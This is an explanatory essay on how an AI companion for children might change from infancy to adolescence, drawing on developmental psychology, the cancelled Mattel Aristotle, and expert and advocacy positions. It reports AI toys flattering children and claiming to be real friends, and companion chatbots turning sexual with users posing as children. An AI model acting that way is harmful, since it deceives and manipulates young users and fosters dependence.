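# How a long-lived AI companion should change as a child grows from toddler to teenager

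## What a long-lived AI companion is, and what changes in a child from one to eighteen

An AI companion is a conversational AI system, in an app, toy or robot, built or used for a continuing personal relationship. A long-lived companion keeps one identity and a memory of one child over years. It might first meet a toddler who knows a handful of words and still be talking to that child as a seventeen-year-old with a private life. Behavior that suited the toddler could be useless or harmful to the teenager. Psychologists, pediatricians, companies and lawmakers disagree about what such a companion should do at each age, and some think it should not exist.

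### Mattel's Aristotle

In January 2017, the toymaker Mattel announced a similar product called Aristotle, a $299 voice-activated speaker with a camera for a child's bedroom. Mattel (2017) promised that it would evolve with the child "from infancy to adolescence". For a baby, it would track sleep, feeding and diaper changes, play a lullaby when the baby cried, and reorder diapers when they ran low. For a toddler, it would teach letters, numbers and first words, using a green or red light to mark answers right or wrong. For an older child, it would help with homework, play music and be an opponent in two-player voice games, and for a "tween" it would teach foreign languages. It would have the same personality at every age, that of a supposed descendant of the philosopher Aristotle.

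Mattel's chief products officer, Robb Fujioka, told Wilson (2017), in *Tech In Toyland*, that most baby products "don't grow with you" and that the company had spent a lot of time on how this one would age. But the device would grow mostly by adding functions. Apart from the nursery features, which any child outgrows, the announcement included no plan for the device to do less as the child became able to do more. It also included nothing about the child's friends. The list stopped at the tween years, so despite the word "adolescence", Mattel had announced nothing for teenagers.

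Opposition formed that spring. Fujioka had conceded that "we just don't know" how Aristotle would affect development, and had said that children would form emotional ties to it, "hopefully" of the right types. The Campaign for Commercial-Free Childhood, an American advocacy group, collected replies from specialists in *Experts and Advocates Ask Mattel to Stop AI "Aristotle"* (2017). The pediatrician Dipesh Navsaria argued that a baby who wakes at night needs a caregiver to judge whether to step in or let the child settle alone. Robert Needlman, also a pediatrician, argued that much of the benefit of a bedtime story comes from the ritual and the physical closeness, which a recorded voice lacks. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to machines, answered Fujioka, "With this object, there are no right ties." Others objected to the data the device would gather and to its use for selling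 things to children.

Strict data law could in principle resolve the complaint about marketing, and a much better machine might ease some of Navsaria's worry about judgment. No improvement would satisfy Turkle, because she objects to the bond itself. Jennifer Radesky, a pediatrician who had written national guidelines on media for young children, raised another worry in the Los Angeles Times article *Mattel scraps Aristotle, a kid-focused AI device* (2017). She feared that a piece of technology might become "the most responsive household member" to a child who is crying or wants to learn. This concern grows as the product gets better, so it is more pressing for the systems of 2026 than it was for Aristotle.

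In late September two members of Congress, Edward Markey and Joe Barton, wrote to ask Mattel how it would store children's data. On October 2 Golin and O'Heaney (2017), who ran the two groups behind the petitions, sent the company more than 15,000 signatures, 62 of them from experts in child development, education and privacy. Mattel cancelled Aristotle two days later. The campaigners took credit, but Mattel said that a new chief technology officer, who had joined in July, had reviewed the device and decided against it. Golin and O'Heaney's letter acknowledged that the company had already postponed the launch beyond 2017. The episode is good evidence of what a large company thought it could sell and what specialists feared, but it provides no evidence about children because Aristotle never went on sale.

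### What the years add

*Beyond algorithms* (Vosloo and Aptel, 2025), an article for UNICEF's research office, describes AI companions as apps whose purpose is to form and maintain bonds with users. It notes that these apps send messages and voice notes unprompted, and that mainstream chatbots are acquiring the same features. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of AI design for teenagers, notes that a general chatbot can also become a companion in private. For example, a homework program is a companion if a lonely thirteen-year-old confides in it every night, even if its maker did not intend it to be one.

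A companion's long life matters because a reply that is harmless once can do harm when it is repeated. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a study coach that begins by encouraging a child to persist and ask questions. Over some weeks, the child stops working alone, starts to judge their own worth by the coach's feedback, and asks parents, teachers or friends for help less often. A reviewer who read any one of these exchanges might see nothing wrong with it.

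To look for such drift, Shen and colleagues had six AI models talk with simulated users at four stages of development, from early childhood to the twenties, and at three levels of psychological vulnerability. Each of the 432 trials ran for 30 simulated days, and each day was scored for safety from 0 to 4. By day 30, the running average of the scores was still at or above the first day's score in 37.5% to 55.6% of trials, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate long-term safety, most of all for adolescents.

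That conclusion is less certain than it looks. The share has to start at 100%, because on the first day the running average is the first day's score. If later scores varied randomly with no trend, the average would still end up below the first day's score in roughly half of the trials, and the combined figure for the six models is 47%. On this measure, a simulated relationship that goes bad is hard to tell apart from random variation. The users were also simulated, and the trials lasted thirty days, about half of one percent of fifteen years.

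The experiment's framework is more useful here than the curves because it shows how one concern changes with age. For emotional dependence, Shen and colleagues examine how a companion handles separation from a child aged three to six, whether it reconnects a child aged seven to thirteen with real life, and where it sets limits on intimacy with a teenager.

### Attachment, scaffolding and parasocial relationships

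Much of the argument about companions borrows from attachment theory, which the British psychiatrist John Bowlby and the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed from the 1950s on. *An Ethological Approach to Personality Development* (Ainsworth and Bowlby, 1991) traces the theory to their colleague James Robertson's observations of young children separated from their families in hospitals and other institutions. The children first protested, then despaired, and finally seemed detached, especially when the separation lasted more than a week or so. When they were reunited with their mothers, their attachment had survived but had become anxious. Bowlby could find no existing theory that explained this. He proposed that babies have built-in behaviors, such as crying, clinging and following, that become directed at a particular caregiver and whose biological function is protection. Ainsworth then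 tested the idea by observing mothers and infants in Uganda and Baltimore.

Pain, illness, fright or separation switches the attachment system on, and the child seeks comfort from an attachment figure, meaning a particular familiar person. Comfort switches the system off, and the child goes back to exploring. The attachment figure is therefore both a safe haven in distress and a secure base from which to explore when calm. The secure base makes attachment different from mere dependence, because a child who is sure of help can venture further away. *The relationship between attachment and mental health at work* calls this the "dependency paradox": the more support people feel they have, the more autonomous they can become.

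Ainsworth took part of this from her teacher in Toronto, William Blatz. In his view, a small child's security rests on parents. The child's own skill and knowledge gradually supply some security, but Blatz thought that nobody could rely on these alone. An adult also needs a relationship with someone of the same generation in which each provides a secure base for the other. On this account, the child has to learn to give comfort as well as receive it, and a companion that needs no comfort offers little practice in giving it.

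In *Attachment Goes to Court*, a consensus statement for family courts by Forslund, Granqvist and colleagues (2021), seventy researchers set out to correct several mistakes in popular versions of attachment theory. As Child & Family Blog's *How to apply attachment theory in family courts* (2021) summarizes the statement, children attach to several caregivers at once, given enough time and comfort from each, and generally benefit from having them. Insecure attachment, in which the child expects a caregiver to be relatively unavailable, is normal and found in nearly half of the general population. It is associated with somewhat worse development on average but does little to predict how any one child will develop. Since a second source of comfort is not in itself a rival to the first, an AI companion would not threaten a child's bond with a caregiver merely by offering comfort. But a strongly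 distressed infant generally wants physical contact, which a speaker cannot give, and comfort by words alone comes later in development.

Scaffolding is a theory about help with tasks. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that the best place to teach lies between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with a more able partner. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the word "scaffolding" for such help in 1976, in a study of a tutor who helped children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. In good scaffolding, the tutor gives more help after a failure, less after a success, and eventually none. Şahin, in a 2026 essay on AI tools for children, applies the idea to language models, which should give hints before full answers and then fade, or withdraw their support, as the child becomes competent. The theory does not settle whether comfort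 and company should fade in the same way, since people do not outgrow the need for company the way they outgrow the need for help with blocks.

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a character or media figure that does not know the person. The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described it in 1956, with radio and television performers in mind. A preschooler who loves a cartoon animal has such a bond. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, think this description no longer fits, because AI toys respond to what the particular child says, store earlier conversations, and give praise and comfort. But they also observe that the toys have no needs of their own, so a child never has to console them or repair their hurt feelings. Because the bond is still one-sided in this respect, some findings about television characters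 may also apply to AI companions. Only research on companions can show which ones do.

### The child at each age

**Toddlers (1 to 3)** are forming their first attachments and learning their first language, and both depend on other people's attention. They work out what early words refer to by looking at the same thing as a caregiver (reviewed in de Villiers and de Villiers, 2025, *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*). At around 18 months they begin to understand that another person may want something different than they do. Toddlers need contingent responses from a partner, meaning replies whose timing and content depend on what the child has just done. The Center on the Developing Child at Harvard calls the resulting exchange "serve and return".

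**Preschool children (3 to 6)** pretend a great deal, and their ideas about what is alive and what has a mind are still unsettled. They credit toys and other objects with feelings and intentions, a tendency that Jean Piaget, cited by Şahin, called animism. At this age they also come to understand that a person can believe something false. In a test described by de Villiers and de Villiers, a woman says she has found her slipper, but the thing is really a mouse. When asked what she said she found, three-year-olds consistently answer "mouse", although they have just heard the right answer, while four- and five-year-olds answer "slipper". To succeed, a child must hold two versions of events in mind and suppress the true one. This suggests that a three-year-old will understand little of a warning that a machine can be mistaken, though the test wasn't designed to show that. Preschool also teaches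 children to share toys and follow common rules.

**School-age children (6 to 11)** get much better at understanding what other people think and feel. They learn that people hide their emotions, that one person can be wrong about what another thinks, and that a sarcastic speaker means the opposite of what they say. Their idea of friendship changes too. The psychologist Robert Selman interviewed children about their friends and found that younger children mostly counted whoever they were playing with as a friend, while older ones expected a fair exchange with rules, such as taking turns, keeping promises, and returning favors. A companion that never wants a turn of its own can neither break these rules nor enforce them.

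In **early adolescence (11 to 14)**, friends begin to expect intimacy, which means sharing secrets and keeping them. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* places belonging and status among peers at the center of this period. It also reports that the drive for autonomy develops faster than critical judgment, and that control over emotions is still developing. A thirteen-year-old may therefore want to keep a relationship private but be poor at noticing when it is going wrong.

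In **later adolescence (14 to 18)**, young people work out who they are, what they value and whom they love, and they prepare to live without daily care. Blatz's mutual kind of security should start to appear with close friends and romantic partners. Parents remain important as a safe haven, but the teenager increasingly decides when to turn to them. Many people this age want to become someone else, but a companion they have had since early childhood would hold a longer record of them than any new friend could.

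These bands are averages, and their edges are conventions. Shen and colleagues group twelve-year-olds with seven-year-olds, while the bands here group them with fourteen-year-olds. Selman's own stages overlapped by years. *The Relation Between Emotion Understanding and Theory of Mind in Children* reports large individual differences in how children come to understand minds, even where the order of the steps is the same, and the order itself may vary. In some studies, Chinese children understood that seeing leads to knowing before they understood that beliefs differ, the reverse of the usual Western sequence. Early access to language also matters. Deaf children of hearing parents who don't get early access to sign language can reach the same steps much later, even with no other developmental problem. A companion can therefore use a child's age only as a rough guide and has to learn much of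 the rest by getting to know the child.

### How little research concerns the relationship itself

All of this developmental science comes from studies of children growing up among people. There is little research on children and AI companions, and no study has followed children with one companion from toddlerhood to adolescence. Shah and Murphy-Reuter, writing for the Brookings Institution in August 2026, report that the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, where Murphy-Reuter works, reviewed more than 30 public documents on children and AI from 2020 to 2025. Only 5.26% dealt with how AI affects the way children form relationships and attachments.

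Two documents out of 38 would produce exactly that percentage, so one more relevant report would have raised it by half. Shah and Murphy-Reuter refer to published research, but the documents were policy briefs, white papers and reports. Laboratory studies of children with robots or voice assistants would mostly appear elsewhere. The review also seems to be part of a project that Digital Wellness Lab's *Developing Actionable AI Guidelines for Early Childhood* describes, and that project covers only ages two to six. The number therefore measures how seldom the organizations that write guidance on AI and young children have considered attachment. This is a narrower finding than a general absence of research, but it matters in practice because such guidance is written for product designers.

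Shah and Murphy-Reuter want studies of how children's attachments to conversational AI form and change over time, which is the evidence most needed to design a long-lived companion. Until those studies exist, the developmental background supports only modest rules: the companion should fit its help to what the particular child can do, reduce that help as the child improves, and send a small child to an adult when something goes wrong. Even sending the child to an adult is not yet standard. One of the two researchers watched a talking stuffed toy run out of battery and tell a five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that the child ask a parent. The child went through the house looking for one.

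## The view that children should have no artificial friend

Turkle objected that no tie to a device like Aristotle could be right. By 2026 many pediatricians, psychiatrists and campaigners held some version of that view. They argue that children learn from the difficulty of dealing with people, and that very young children should not be exposed to something whose effects are unknown. Several of the view's most forceful advocates do not call for a complete ban.

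### The argument from friction

Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, gives deaf children cochlear implants. Michigan Public's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026) recounts that some of her patients learned to talk fairly easily while others struggled, although all could now hear. Her search for the reason led her to research on the back-and-forth between small children and their caregivers. Suskind's *Human Raised* (2026) applies that research to AI.

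One of Suskind's examples is Arthur, a colleague's son who did not speak. When he wanted water, his mother kept misunderstanding him, so he invented a way of clearing his throat to ask for it, and she learned what it meant. Suskind told a University of Chicago podcast that the misunderstanding and repair were "the developmental curriculum". A partner that understood Arthur at once would have given him no reason to invent the signal, and his mother's effort to understand it showed him that a failed exchange can be put right.

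Suskind calls the danger "artificial attachment". She contrasts it with insecure attachment, and fears that children partly raised by perfectly responsive machines will "expect everybody in the world to be always responsive". She compares them to a child brought up on fruit snacks who finds real fruit not quite sweet enough. This is a prediction, and no one has observed the pattern in children.

Todd Grindal, president of the education division at the research institute SRI, is more concerned with what children learn from other children. In *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, he writes that most children under five assume everyone sees, thinks and feels as they do, and that a few minutes of sharing toys with another toddler corrects them. A companion that never refuses, misunderstands or leaves would not correct this assumption. He adds that children come to resemble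 the company they keep. In the 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald, and stopped after nine months because Donald was behaving like a chimpanzee. The story concerns only one boy, and Gua was hardly a compliant playmate, so it may illustrate imitation but is not evidence about what children learn from friction with playmates.

The psychologist Mitchell Prinstein described a vicious circle to a Senate subcommittee on September 16, 2025. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein (2025) writes that teenagers who lack the skills for friendship retreat to a chatbot, where they get no practice with people. As a result, people reject them again, and they go back to the chatbot.

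These critics could find plenty of examples in products on sale in 2026. Researchers at Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, tested three talking toys for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). When one tester asked the robot Miko 3 whether it liked their talks as much as she did, it replied, "Not as much as I like you." Another toy, Bondu, responded to a worry about overuse with "I'm real as your friend".

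### Does every partner have to be difficult?

Dolls, picture books and some grandparents offer a child little resistance. Suskind herself accepts an easy partner in at least one case. In a randomized study by her colleague Sarah Sebo, children who read aloud to a robot showed fewer physical signs of stress than those who read to a person. Suskind would consider such robots, in a limited and therapeutic way, for children who find reading hard, provided that the children also learn to read to people.

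With that concession, the argument becomes about how much time a child spends with an AI companion. Half an hour a day with an undemanding reading partner is very different from having a companion available at every waking moment for fifteen years. Nobody knows at what point between the two harm would begin. The comparison with fruit snacks also depends on the assumption that easy company makes ordinary company harder to bear. A study could test this, but Suskind and Grindal infer it from how children develop among people.

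A designer could add some of the friction Suskind wants by building a companion that could learn a child's odd signal, admit a mistake and insist on its turn in a game. Today's toys already misunderstand children a good deal. In Common Sense Media's tests, Miko 3 mistook a remark for a song request and began playing "Mary Had a Little Lamb". When the tester pressed the stop button, the toy advised checking with a grown-up and resumed the song. A child would learn little from that because nothing the child did could correct the mistake, whereas Arthur's mother changed in response to him.

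A companion programmed to refuse sometimes still could not provide all of this friction, because the child would have no tired or busy person to consider. Better machines would also add to Grindal's other worry. He thinks most preschoolers can tell today's AI from a person because it pauses too long or sounds mechanical, but he calls these flaws "fixable engineering problems". Once engineers fix them, he expects children to bond with the machine as a feeling friend. The friction argument is a good case against a compliant companion that takes up much of a child's social life, but it does not show that a small amount of artificial company does harm.

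### The argument from precaution

Babies learn language much better from a live person than from a screen. Patricia Kuhl, a developmental psychologist at the University of Washington, proposed that social interaction opens a "social gate" to learning. Television cannot open this gate because it does not respond to the child. Suskind thinks AI can open it, and may therefore shape a young brain in ways nobody can yet predict. She considers this more serious in the first years than later, because small children are still forming the brain circuits that later learning and relationships depend on.

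But if AI opens the gate, it should also be able to teach. Axios' *Chatbots' new job* reports early studies in which children who talked through a story with an AI learned more words than children who only listened, in some cases about as many as with a human partner. Kuhl's idea gives a reason to think the effects could be large, but not that they would be bad.

Suskind draws a comparison with the history of infant formula. In the nineteenth century the German chemist Justus von Liebig devised an early substitute for human milk. A French physician tried it on four newborns, and all died within days. She concludes that people should be slow to engineer a substitute for something as complex as a caregiver. Yet later formulas have safely fed many babies, including those whose mothers could not nurse. The comparison supports testing before sale better than it supports a permanent ban.

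Such testing has barely begun. Scott Kollins, a psychologist and the chief medical officer of the family software company Aura, told Axios that the effect of chatbots on small children was "all conjecture" so far. Common Sense Media tested AI toys with researchers rather than children, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13, so its advice about children of five and under rests mainly on general knowledge of development. The group rated 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, but because the testers deliberately raised subjects such as self-harm, that figure does not estimate what an ordinary child would hear. Only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, though a third were unsure whether there had been one.

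The advocates also disagree about who is most at risk. Grindal thinks the danger is greatest for the youngest, since most teenagers know that a companion differs from a person and can keep a distance from it that preschoolers cannot. Prinstein warns against treating adolescents as better protected. He says the years from about 10 to 25 bring more change than any period except infancy, and that the craving for social reward rises at puberty, long before the capacity for self-control matures. If Prinstein is right, a companion that has relaxed its limits as the child grew might have to tighten them again at ten or eleven.

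### The child who has nobody

People who argue for precaution usually count the harm a product might do but not the harm of going without it. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, objects to blanket bans for this reason. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) calls instead for parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children keep access to tools that benefit them. One possible benefit is relief from loneliness. The JAMA Pediatrics article *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026) lists this benefit but also warns that relationships with AI often involve no negotiation or sacrifice. Without an AI companion, a child who has no one to talk to may watch television or sit in silence instead.

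Suskind acknowledges part of this problem in *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (Axios, 2026), where she says that some parents will have the time to give their children a low-tech childhood, "and others will get the artificial replacement". But a ban would not give those other parents more time, so it would help their children only if someone also paid for childcare or other human company.

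The usual reply is that isolated children are also the most likely to become dependent. Common Sense Media warns that a toy can become their refuge from the difficulty of making friends. According to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, teenagers with mental health problems may also be especially vulnerable to harm and dependency. Prinstein cites studies that link using AI for companionship with greater loneliness among adolescents, but surveys taken at one time cannot show which came first. The group is not tiny. In Prinstein's survey of more than 2,000 middle schoolers, reported in SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), roughly two to four children per classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with a human peer.

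Going without an artificial companion does a toddler little harm as long as adults do their part, but it may do some teenagers considerable harm. If no adult responds to a two-year-old, the child urgently needs one who will, and a machine that kept the child quiet could hide the neglect. A thirteen-year-old without friends may have loving parents who cannot provide a friend on demand.

### What professional and campaign bodies advise

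Common Sense Media takes the strictest position. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (April 30, 2025) advised, after tests with psychiatrists from Stanford, that nobody under 18 should use AI companions such as Character.AI or Replika. Nina Vasan, one of the psychiatrists, told Sanford (2025), in *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, that she would want more studies before deciding whether the apps suit children. In January 2026 Common Sense Media added that children of 5 and under should have no AI toys and that parents should be cautious with them from 6 to 12. Its *AI in the Toy Box* repeats the under-18 rule and notes that companions and AI toys share key features. The combined rules are odd because they allow parents, with caution, to give a nine-year-old a robot sold as a companion, but say a seventeen-year-old should not use a companion app.

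**UNICEF Innocenti**, the research office of the UN children's agency, has asked for better design but has not set a minimum age. Samia Firmino studied more than 100 AI companions, 11 of them in depth, and told the apps she was a child. Most of the replies raised serious safety concerns, and some turned sexual immediately. One chatbot asked her age, adjusted its answers and urged her to report harmful behavior. In *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (July 9, 2025), Firmino and Vosloo take this as proof that protection is possible. They also report UNICEF's recommendation that companies disclose that a chatbot is not human and never design one to create emotional dependency.

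The **American Psychological Association** (APA), for which Prinstein testified, holds that AI systems built for adults are inappropriate for young people. He asked Congress to require independent testing before release and protective default settings, and to fund long-term research, but he did not ask for a ban. He acknowledged that AI for toddlers might offer "unique learning and developmental opportunities" if its makers built it around children's well-being. His testimony has sections on ages 0 to 6 and roughly 10 to 25, but none on the years between. In February 2026 he complained to the Kansas Legislature (2026) that governments had put few guardrails in place. That August the APA began working with OpenAI, which announced the collaboration in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026).

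In *AI Chatbots* (July 2026), the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP) describes companions as "not safe for children" and asks parents to strongly consider restricting or removing access. AACAP also advises parents to discourage teenagers from using them "until they are mature enough". It gives no age, so families have to decide when that is.

### A tool but never a friend

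AACAP also wants parents to explain that companions are "tools—not real friends, therapists, or partners". Under this milder version of the view, a child may use AI as a tool but not for company. Suskind takes a similar position on children past the first years. She opposes leaving them alone with AI but does not want to bar it entirely.

Robert Grundmeier, a pediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, puts it as "AI is a tool, not a companion". He led a review of generative AI that the journal Pediatrics published on March 4, 2026. The Children’s Hospital of Philadelphia summarizes its findings at three stages:

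| Age | Possible benefits | Main risks | Advice to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Interactive stories that build vocabulary | Confusing AI with human interaction | Put people first and view AI content with the child |
| 6 to 11 | Personalized lessons, help with learning gaps, art and writing | Believing false information, handing over homework | Encourage a questioning attitude |
| 12 and over | Digital literacy, help choosing a college, perhaps less loneliness | Less time face to face, unsafe replies about mental health or suicide | Set boundaries and protect the teenager's own social life and thinking |

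Almost every benefit in the table comes from using AI as a tool. The one exception, relief from loneliness, appears only in adolescence. Grundmeier's main worry about companionship, that children will form wrong "mental models" of how people treat each other, is greatest at the youngest stage. But the review is weak evidence. It drew on 55 publications, including nearly three dozen peer-reviewed studies as well as news articles, blog posts and pending bills. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI is reshaping childhood* (2026), Grundmeier said that rigorous research was still scarce and that he hoped later work would allow concrete recommendations.

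It is also hard to keep a tool from becoming a friend, because that depends partly on how the child sees it. In an Aura report that Axios cites, nearly half of children aged 7 to 11 said talking to a digital companion felt like talking to a character or a friend. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it, according to his parents' lawsuit. A company that wants to sell only a tool has to leave out what Common Sense Media identifies as bonding features, such as professed feelings and memory of earlier talks. A long-lived companion has such a memory by definition, so even the milder view rules it out.

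### What the view asks of a product at each age

**At 2**, under this view, a child should have no product that converses with them. Suskind is wary of any AI that interacts directly with children in their first three to five years, but she welcomes AI that relieves parents of chores such as planning meals.

**For 5-year-olds**, Common Sense Media still advises against any AI toy. Grundmeier would allow AI stories if a parent sits with the child and preferably checks the material first. The parent should operate such a storyteller, and it should have no personality that the child could become attached to.

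**At 9**, a child can use AI to practice a skill. Grundmeier describes a family that used it to write short passages for a boy who had trouble with reading comprehension. If a child calls the program a best friend, it should kindly say that it is a computer program, and it should not call the child its best friend in return.

**At 13**, a child may still use AI for schoolwork but should not have a continuing AI companion. Some teenagers will confide in a homework program anyway, so it needs to respond safely to any sign of danger and be able to bring in a person who can help.

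**At 16**, Common Sense Media still opposes an artificial friend, while AACAP's answer depends on the teenager's maturity. A tool can help a teenager choose a college or a career. It could also let them rehearse a difficult conversation, which Grindal counts among the helpful uses, as long as the real conversation follows.

The evidence supports following this view closely until about age five, because the effects on younger children are unknown and a child with attentive adults loses little by waiting. For teenagers, it supports a narrower rule that a companion should not pretend to be human, flatter the user or try to prolong the conversation, and should steer a lonely teenager toward other people. Nobody has yet shown that a companion following this rule would do a sixteen-year-old more harm than good.

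## The views that a companion should step back, or stay the same friend

Other people accept that a child may have a companion but disagree about whether it should change. Some think it should work like a good tutor, doing less as the child learns to do more and taking up less of the child's life as human friendships grow. Others value a companion because it remains one familiar character that knows the child through a change of school, a divorce or a long illness. Mattel planned something close to this for Aristotle, which was meant to keep one personality from infancy to the tween years.

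### Help that shrinks as a skill grows

*Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) sets out an exact rule for when a tutor should step back. David Wood, one of the psychologists who introduced the word "scaffolding", later worked with Heather Wood on a computer program that taught algebra using this rule, which they based on studies of human tutors. When a learner gets into trouble, the tutor offers help at once. If the learner is still stuck, the next hint is more explicit, and after about three hints the tutor gives the answer or demonstrates the next step. After a success, the tutor gives less help. Wood and Wood call this tutoring contingent because the amount of help depends on the learner's last result.

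Their program had five levels of hint, from a brief comment on whether a move was right to a demonstration of the next move. If a pupil succeeded after a level 3 hint, the program gave a level 2 hint at the next request, but if the pupil was still stuck and asked again, it gave a level 4 hint.

Wood and Wood tested the program on algebra, but the same steps could in principle help a child join a game. For example, a child who wants to join others playing shop at recess might tell the companion about it after school.

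| Level of help | What the companion might say |
|---|---|
| 1 | "You could go and see what they're playing." |
| 2 | "What do you think their game needs?" |
| 3 | "A shop needs customers. You could be one." |
| 4 | "Try walking up and asking, 'How much are the apples?'" |
| 5 | "Let's practice with your dad. He can be the shopkeeper." |

A five-year-old who has stood at the edge of the playground all week might start at level 5, with a parent. If the child joins the game the next day, the companion drops to level 4 the next time the subject comes up. By seven, the child might need only the question at level 2. By nine, the companion would usually leave the subject alone unless the child raised it. Because the level depends on how the child is doing rather than on age, a nine-year-old who has just changed schools might need level 4 again for a few weeks.

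Friendship fits the rule less well than algebra does, because other children may turn away a child who asks perfectly well. A companion that treated this as the child's failure would coach harder, when the child might need comfort or a kinder group. The companion also wasn't at the playground and has to rely on what the child reports, so a shy child who never mentioned the playground would get no coaching. Wood and Wood had a similar problem. Their program could not detect a puzzled face, so they left pupils to ask for help, although they knew that weaker learners may not realize they need it or may be reluctant to ask. Among the 20 of their 42 pupils who knew the least algebra at the start, those who tended to ask for help instead of risking a mistake learned more.

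The rule has also lost some support. It owes much of its reputation to a 1978 experiment in which only eight children received contingent teaching, as Hendrick notes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*. In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds, randomly assigning each to contingent teaching, demonstration, spoken instruction, or a mix of the last two. The tutors followed their instructions about as accurately as those in 1978, but contingent teaching did not help the children do better when they later worked alone.

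Nienke Smit, who led the replication, told Hendrick that three-year-olds may not sustain attention well enough to benefit, so the result may not hold for a child of seven. She does not want teachers to give up on scaffolding. She advises them to tolerate the discomfort of watching a child struggle, but says "don't walk away". David Wood himself came to doubt that anyone can say in advance how long to leave a learner struggling. A companion's designer can still aim for the child's independence, but has no proven formula for when to help.

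### Handing over to an adult

A machine can leave too much to a child, as the talking toy did when its battery went flat and a five-year-old went looking for a charger. He and a six-year-old had named the toy Gremmy, tied a bow around one of its ears and tucked it into a doll's bed beside their stuffed animals. If the boy could not find a charger, a good tutor would have offered more help, which the toy could not do with an empty battery.

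Shah and Murphy-Reuter want makers to build in cues that direct the child to a trusted adult at such moments. Before its battery ran out, Gremmy could have said, "My battery is nearly empty. Please take me to a grown-up." With a nine-year-old, it could just say, "Please plug me in." The choice between sending a child to an adult and letting the child handle the problem matters much more when the child has a nightmare, a stomach ache or a frightening secret. A five-year-old's companion should step back by handing the problem to an adult rather than leaving the child to solve it.

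### From less help to less closeness

Few people would object to a companion that stops explaining how to join a game once the child knows how. A more ambitious proposal is that the relationship itself should become less central. In *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, a policy paper for the American Institute for Boys and Men, Gill suggests how a companion could encourage this. It would prompt young teenagers to take small steps, such as texting a classmate, and would end practice for a difficult conversation with a plan to share with a friend or mentor. It would also keep quiet hours on school nights and intervene more if a user showed signs of dependence or of withdrawing from other people.

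That last suggestion has to depart from the tutoring rule. Applying the rule literally to companionship would give a child who had just lost a friend more of the companion, which could worsen the cycle of rejection and retreat that Prinstein described. It would also make the companion less warm on the day the child made a friend, in effect punishing the child for succeeding. A better design would reduce the coaching as the child's skill grew but stay just as warm, and would let time with new friends replace time with the companion.

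### The case for a friend who stays the same

A companion that stays the same has the most to offer children who cannot count on the same people being there next year. Gill also makes part of this case, writing that companions may help boys through a bereavement, their parents' divorce or a move, and that some boys with autism or ADHD use them to soften rejection or rehearse encounters that make them anxious. In a British survey that Gill cites, a quarter of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, compared with 9% of all children. The survey shows a need, but it does not show that chatbots meet it. Gill shares the worry that vulnerable users are more prone to dependence, and adds that they are more likely to suffer if they lose access to a companion.

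For children who are ill, the evidence comes from PARO, a therapy robot shaped like a seal. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) cites research in which PARO reduced stress and pain in children and adults. PARO does not hold conversations, so a child may get this kind of comfort from a machine that has no information about the child's history.

Researchers have done much more work with autistic children, who often find unpredictable social situations stressful. A robot that behaves in much the same way every day might give them a calmer place to practice. Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018), in *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, placed a robot in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12 for a month. The robot was an early version of Jibo, which is a foot high, sits on a table, and has animated eyes and a head and body that turn. For up to 30 minutes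 a day, it told a story and led games on a touch screen for the child and a caregiver. In one game, the child built a rocket while the caregiver looked away, then told the caregiver how to build the same one.

The robot also modeled shared attention by looking at the child, then the screen, then the caregiver, to encourage the child to follow its gaze. Its software made a game harder when the child got more than 75% of the answers right and easier when the child got fewer than 25%.

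To test whether the robot's effects carried over to people, the researchers measured joint attention, the ability to follow and share another person's focus, while each child played with an adult and no robot. The nine children with usable scores averaged 16.9 a month before the robot arrived, 15.7 on its first day, 20.9 on its last day and 18.2 a month after it left. The rise during the robot's month was statistically significant. About half of the gain remained a month later, but with so few children that could have been chance. Caregivers also reported that the children made more eye contact and tried more often to communicate, both with them and with other people.

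The study had no control group. Scores did not rise between the first two tests, so practice with the test is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the caregivers also spent about half an hour a day playing with their children, and that may have helped as much as the robot did.

The trial is better evidence for a robot that helps a child and a parent play together than for one that offers lasting friendship. Someone who favors constancy could take the partial loss as a reason to leave the robot in the home, but this robot was hardly a constant friend. It changed its difficulty to suit the child, stopped after half an hour, and kept turning the child toward an adult.

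A child's affection for a robot can sometimes lead the child toward other people by itself. The *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) include a report on a seven-year-old autistic boy who had a robot called Kiwi at home for 37 days and used it 20 times, for about 11 minutes on average. He was hesitant at first, then grew fond of it and wanted to share it with his friends, his therapist and his social worker. This is only one case, but a designer would hope to see the same in other children.

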